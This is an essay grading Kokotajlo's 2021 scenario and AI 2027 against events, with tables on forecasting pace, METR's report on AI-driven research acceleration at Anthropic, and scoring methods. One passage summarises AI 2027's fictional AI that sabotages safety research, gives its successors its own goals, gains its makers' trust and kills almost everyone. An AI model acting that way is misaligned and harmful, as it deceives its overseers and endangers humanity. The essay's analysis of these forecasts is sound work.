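*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had come true, wrote the most plausible 2023 he could think of, and so on. He worked in this order because most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, which is not how real events unfold. Each chapter therefore predicts what would happen if the earlier chapters were right, and a later one can fail simply because an earlier one did. Kokotajlo expected the world to depart from his story quickly. He challenged anyone who criticized him for this to produce a scenario from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

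His main claims compare with events as follows:

| Chapter | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 | Right |
| 2023 | The hype is "insane", and revenue repays training costs within about a year | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion | Right |
| 2023 | Self-driving cars do not seem close | Waymo was selling driverless rides in two American cities | Mostly wrong |
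| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10^25 operations | xAI's Grok-2 took about 3 × 10^25 | Close |
| 2024 | Hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Both kept growing | Wrong |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
| 2025 | Developers make models think for longer instead of making them bigger | Companies had begun selling such models in late 2024 | Right |
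| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero played at a high level in 2022 | Three years too late |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally become useful | They did | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | More than a billion people use AI | Too low |
| 2026 | AI has not sped up world economic growth | No large effect is visible yet | Right so far |
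| 2026 | Political camps live on separate internets, each with its own AI censorship and propaganda | They do not | Wrong |

Some of these verdicts depend on how one reads the chapter headings. Kokotajlo placed a "full-on chip battle" between the United States and China, with export controls, in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* counts this as an error because the American restrictions began in late 2022. But the chapter says only that the battle was under way in 2024, which is true.

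Kokotajlo expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, which he thought would teach them to act on their own. He called this prediction "totally wrong" in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Companies instead trained their models on programming, mathematics and web research, but the models still learned to browse the web and work unattended at about the time he had predicted.

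He also expected people to play video games with their AI companions. He told Collier that he should have done a rough calculation first, which would have shown that processing video is expensive and that few customers would pay much extra for it. O'Neill had made a similar mistake on a much larger scale when he assumed that if engineers could build something, somebody would pay for it.

Kokotajlo was most wrong about propaganda. In the scenario, political campaigns, governments and technology companies use AI to steer people's opinions from 2024 onwards. By 2026, Western liberals, Western conservatives, China and Russia each have their own part of the internet. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, perhaps because American technology companies stopped taking sides as openly as they had in 2021. But he also thought that AI propaganda might be as common as he had predicted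 without anybody noticing. That could be true of hidden persuasion, but everybody would have noticed if the internet had split up in this way.

The scenario was too cautious in places. In its chapter for 2025, AI systems produce hardly any useful new ideas, and most of what they suggest is plausible nonsense. In 2026, real AI systems were solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

### An independent grading

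*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post on LessWrong, marks 35 claims from the first three chapters:

| Chapter | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

(The post's printed totals for the last two columns are each one too low.)

Kokotajlo was fully right on 54% of the claims, or 73% if we leave out the ambiguous ones, as Karnofsky did for the science fiction writers. Asimov's comparable figure was 44%, but he was predicting more than thirty years ahead. Leaving out the ambiguous claims, Kokotajlo's rate falls from 88% for 2022 to 58% for 2024, as one would expect when each chapter builds on the last.

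The grader spent about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several marks after talking to Eli Lifland, who was then writing *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Some claims are also very vague, such as "the hype is building". The grader thought the technical claims were more accurate than those about society, and Wise found the same pattern in predictions made before 1940.

### Trends, luck and selection

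Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what people could do with the technology of 2021 and what the obvious next step would be. A program that predicts text can become a chatbot, which can write notes to itself to work through a problem in stages, and several such programs can check each other's work. He took the size and cost of future models from trends that Ajeya Cotra had studied. This method explains why he got the order of events right, but he said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

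Nineteen correct claims are also weaker evidence than they appear, because many of them follow from one insight, that large language models would be useful. If they were, chatbots, hype, start-ups and revenue were all likely to follow. A person making these predictions in 2021 would have got most of them right or most of them wrong, depending on whether they had that insight.

People may remember the scenario only because it did well. Suppose that 50 people each wrote a scenario in 2021, and that each had an independent 5% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, and people would probably remember that one. With only five writers, the chance is about 23%.

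The second case is closer to the facts. Kokotajlo knew of no comparable scenario, and he quoted a colleague who had been asking for somebody to write one. At least two newsletters had linked to his essay by the start of September 2021, before any of its predictions could have come true, so some readers thought it worth attention on its merits. Others wrote stories for the same workshop. A fair test would grade all the workshop's stories by the same rules, but nobody appears to have done this.

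The published chapters also leave out the boldest part, a 2027 chapter in which AI takes over. Kokotajlo later explained that he had drafted it but found it difficult to write and never finished. His median date for human-level AI was then about 2029. He thought many readers who expected such AI to be decades away had agreed with his story without noticing where it led. The story's accuracy up to 2026 is good evidence that he understood how language models would develop, but much weaker evidence about a takeover, because nothing that has happened so far tests that part.

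### The storyline of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used the same year-by-year method with far more preparation, including about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from over a hundred people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

AI 2027 follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain. In 2025, it sells AI agents that are impressive but unreliable, and builds the largest data centres in the world. By early 2026, AI is helping the company improve its AI software 50% faster than people could alone. In early 2027, AI is close to doing all of the company's programming, and China steals the company's best model.

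AI then takes over the rest of the research. Each generation builds a better successor in less time than the last, and within about a year the company has a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. One of them resigns and leaks the evidence to The New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

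The story has two endings. If the committee votes to continue, the AI trains its successors to share its goals. It wins the trust of the company and the government, builds an economy of robots, and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If the committee votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design and keeps control of its AI, though only with some luck. Lifland and his co-authors thought the first ending was more likely.

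### The most likely year and the median

AI 2027 is named for the year its authors considered most likely for the arrival of AI at human level or beyond. Their median estimates were somewhat later, so they did not expect it to arrive by then. They added a note explaining this to the scenario's front page in November 2025.

The mode is the most probable year, and the median is the year by which the probability reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to the years before 2027, 18% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 11% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and leaves the other 43% for later years or never. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. This forecaster can name 2027 as the most likely year and still think there is an 82% chance that the event won't happen that year.

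In *50*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety, Filan (2026) asked Lifland how he and his co-authors had chosen the date for *AI 2027*. Lifland said that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The median had moved later by the time they published, but they kept the date because changing the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. The scenario has appendices that estimate when and how fast AI will improve. Lifland said that most of these explain the team's reasoning, and that the team did not calculate the story's dates from them.

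Lifland also explained why a scenario can't consist only of the most likely event at every point. Suppose each month brings a 3% chance of something extraordinary. A writer who always picks the likelier option will never include such an event, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97^33, or about 63%. AI 2027 therefore had to include some particular events that its writers considered improbable. Lifland recalled giving the goals of the AI in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He thought in retrospect that the scenario should have included more surprises, though each one would have been easy for critics to attack.

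### Progress at 65% of the predicted pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, compares the first year of the project's own scenario with what happened. It expresses the results as a "pace multiplier", which is 1 if events move as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if they move half as fast. For example, *AI 2027* had the leading company reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, which gives a pace multiplier of roughly one third.

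| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Leading company's value reaches $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall estimate is that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. This comes from averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories, which gave results from 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule.

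Suppose, for example, that the seven predictions about computing power form one category and are exactly on pace, while the other eight fall into four categories and are all at half pace. The average over all 15 predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15, or 73%. The average over the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60%. The authors preferred the second method because they are more uncertain about what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be. That reason is sensible, but someone who wanted a higher score could have defended the first method.

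The choice matters because the authors use the multiplier to move the story's dates. In *AI 2027*, the passage from automated programming to superintelligence fills the year 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. If the pace is 65%, we divide both numbers by 0.65:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
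| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |

The authors then moved the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected companies to find it harder to keep adding computing power and staff.

A single multiplier conceals large differences between the measures. Revenue was ahead of schedule, while the test score had risen by only 2.5 of the 13 points predicted. The most important measure for a story about AI that improves itself is how much AI speeds up AI research, and this was far behind schedule. AI 2027 had overestimated the starting point. The new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as the old estimate for the beginning of the story, so on this measure almost a year of the scenario had yet to happen.

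One result also changed because of an error in a graph published with AI 2027, which showed the length of programming task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Actual progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the model behind it.

Most of AI 2027's descriptions of 2025 proved accurate, including that agents would bungle ordinary errands while specialised ones changed how programmers work. The authors admitted that some descriptions were already true when they wrote the scenario. A reader asked how they could grade the prediction about the leading company's lead without deciding which company was leading.

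### How the authors' forecasts moved

The authors' expectations moved further from 2027 and then back towards it. They track several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that its maker would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their median dates were:

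| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The change in spring 2026 came mainly from AI's progress in programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed him so much that he lowered the bar for an Automated Coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one. At four months per doubling, the lower bar alone brings the forecast date forward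 by about six months.

By August there was a second method, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains with three of Kokotajlo's estimates. He thought AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, it would arrive in November 2027.

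Lifland and colleagues also graded *AI 2027* again and found that events were moving at 70–90% of its pace. They were still very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a report about one company.

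### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR is a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do. Between August and October 2026, a team of four spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length, reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its staff guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

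Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7, since a pace of 1.9 is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. They calculated that *AI 2027* does not reach this level until five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, Kokotajlo's, had given it a probability of less than 4%.

An overall pace of 1.7 is ahead of a scenario in which AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, because the 1.9 covers only software and models also improve when companies buy more computing power. If software and computing power each supplied half of normal progress, speeding up software 1.9-fold would raise the overall pace to only 1.45.

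The figure of 1.7 depends heavily on two uncertain numbers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how its staff analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. The part due to AI would be:

| Total acceleration | If AI caused 50% of it | If AI caused 80% of it |
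|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

At the top of the table, events would probably be behind the scenario.

A probability below 4% should also have made the authors cautious about the report. For someone who fully trusted Kokotajlo's model to consider the two equally probable, METR's findings would have to be at least 24 times as likely under an acceleration that large as under a smaller one. The authors instead concluded that their model was wrong. This is reasonable if they never fully trusted it, but they could not identify the mistake.

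They checked their new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's ability to choose good experiments gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of how much faster they worked gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the authors' old model that matched an acceleration of 1.7 gave a median of February 2027. These methods don't independently confirm the date, because all of them rely largely on evidence from Anthropic, and the last keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the old model.

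### The redacted evidence

Outsiders cannot check the most important steps. METR's report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that its researchers had found most informative. This includes most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would have shown competitors how to go faster and so increased the danger. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

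Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics had already doubted whether METR could hold Anthropic to account while depending on it for access, and that one sceptic thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR and found the results alarming, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

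In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam called the redactions irresponsible and compared the scenario with figures that other companies had published. On real work inside OpenAI, AI succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the figure was about nine minutes. Estimates from benchmarks were 33 times as high as OpenAI's figure, or almost nine hours. A typical run of the scenario's original model had projected three working weeks by the end of 2026.

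By this measure, events are far behind *AI 2027*. Even the nine hours would have to double almost four times to reach three weeks. The two comparisons are compatible, since AI could speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks under human direction, and METR found that most of the help at Anthropic was of this kind. But "five months ahead" describes only one measurement, not the scenario as a whole.

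Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain it. Both may be right, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

Other observers expressed less certainty about 2027 than the scenario did. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year a little below 50%, and worried that some people were treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. He also thought anyone shocked by METR's report should have changed their mind months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same thing.

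### Arguments for writing one story

Kokotajlo sees scenarios as an addition to ordinary forecasting. He told Collier that a fully worked-out story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, but that writing one can reveal whether a future makes sense. An author may find that every step in an outlandish possibility is reasonable, or that a familiar one has gaps. He said that in 2021 he didn't think to ask how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings until he reached the last chapter. Hardly anybody was asking that question then.

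*AI 2027* had a similar problem with its hopeful ending. Lifland told Filan that he and his co-authors tried to write an ending in which people had plenty of time to make AI safe, but could not find a believable way for governments and companies to agree on a long delay. They settled for a delay of a few months and some good luck. This shows what the five of them found plausible, but it is weaker evidence about the world, because five people may fail to imagine something that later happens.

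Concrete stories also make disagreements easier to find. Two people can argue about a "fast takeoff" while meaning different things by it. If one of them writes down what happens in March 2027, the other can point to the first event that seems wrong. For this reason, AI 2027 offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. It was also meant to reach people who would never read an abstract argument, and Lifland thinks it did.

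### The danger that readers take it as the forecast

Critics mainly object to this same vividness, because experiments suggest that imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. *AI 2027* has one date on its cover and follows one company through one chain of events. Its probabilities are in side panels, appendices and footnotes.

Some readers did take the story as the forecast. The writer of *my ai predictions for 2027*, another LessWrong post, disagreed with the scenario and had pictured drinking eggnog at Christmas 2027 and gloating about being right. One of the scenario's authors replied that all of them also expected the crucial developments to come after 2027. The reply was accurate when he wrote it, but a forecast that needs this explanation has not communicated well. (A year later, it was no longer accurate.)

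The second ending was partly meant to prevent this, because Lifland feared that publishing only one would make the authors seem too confident. But the endings divide only after the takeoff has begun, so comparing them makes readers less sure whether people survive superintelligence without making them less sure that it arrives in 2027. A second story in which AI improves slowly until 2035 would have corrected that impression better.

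The appendices drew a different objection from a physicist, who published a detailed criticism of the model behind the authors' dates. thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought many of the points were good, but complained that the critic expected a forecast to meet the standards of a physics model before anyone used it to make decisions. People do have to make decisions without such models, but the authors' median dates moved by years in both directions within twelve months, which suggests that nobody should plan around any one date.

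### If 2027 passes without a takeoff

If no takeoff happens in 2027, *AI 2027* will be wrong as a story, but its authors always expected that. It would be fairer to score the probabilities they actually held. The table compares the forecaster in the earlier example, who gave 2027 an 18% chance, with the lowest and highest of the authors' November estimates for AI that surpasses top experts before 2028. The last row is a reader who treats the title as a near-certain prediction:

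| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if it fails | Brier score if it comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented forecaster whose modal year is 2027 | 18% | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Lowest author, November 2026 | 35% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Highest author, November 2026 | 65% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Reader who trusts the title | 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The authors' November forecasts therefore leave them more open to being proved wrong than the scenario did. In 2025, an uneventful 2027 would hardly have counted against them. Now it would clearly count against those who gave the higher probabilities, and against the authors' shared forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive that year.

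That shared forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, much as O'Neill's dates assumed that governments would pay. The assumption may well fail, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its work. If governments or companies hold AI back, the forecast will remain untested. The forecasters should say in advance how large a slowdown would count as substantial, because otherwise almost any pause could excuse a failed forecast.

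A prediction that comes true late also deserves some credit. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2029, 57 months after AI 2027 was published instead of 33, the scenario would have run at 58% of its predicted pace. That would be a much smaller error than expecting superintelligence in 2070. But this credit needs a time limit, or the timetable could be extended forever. The forecasters' own ranges provide one. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, so if none exists by then, his forecast will have failed badly. Lifland's range ran to 2070, which makes his forecast less likely to fail but much harder to test.

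The later events need to be judged separately, each once its conditions have arisen. If AI automates its own research, people can check whether superintelligence follows within about a year, whether China has stolen the leading model, and whether the AI has goals that its makers did not intend. If AI has not automated its own research by the end of 2027, none of these claims will have been tested.
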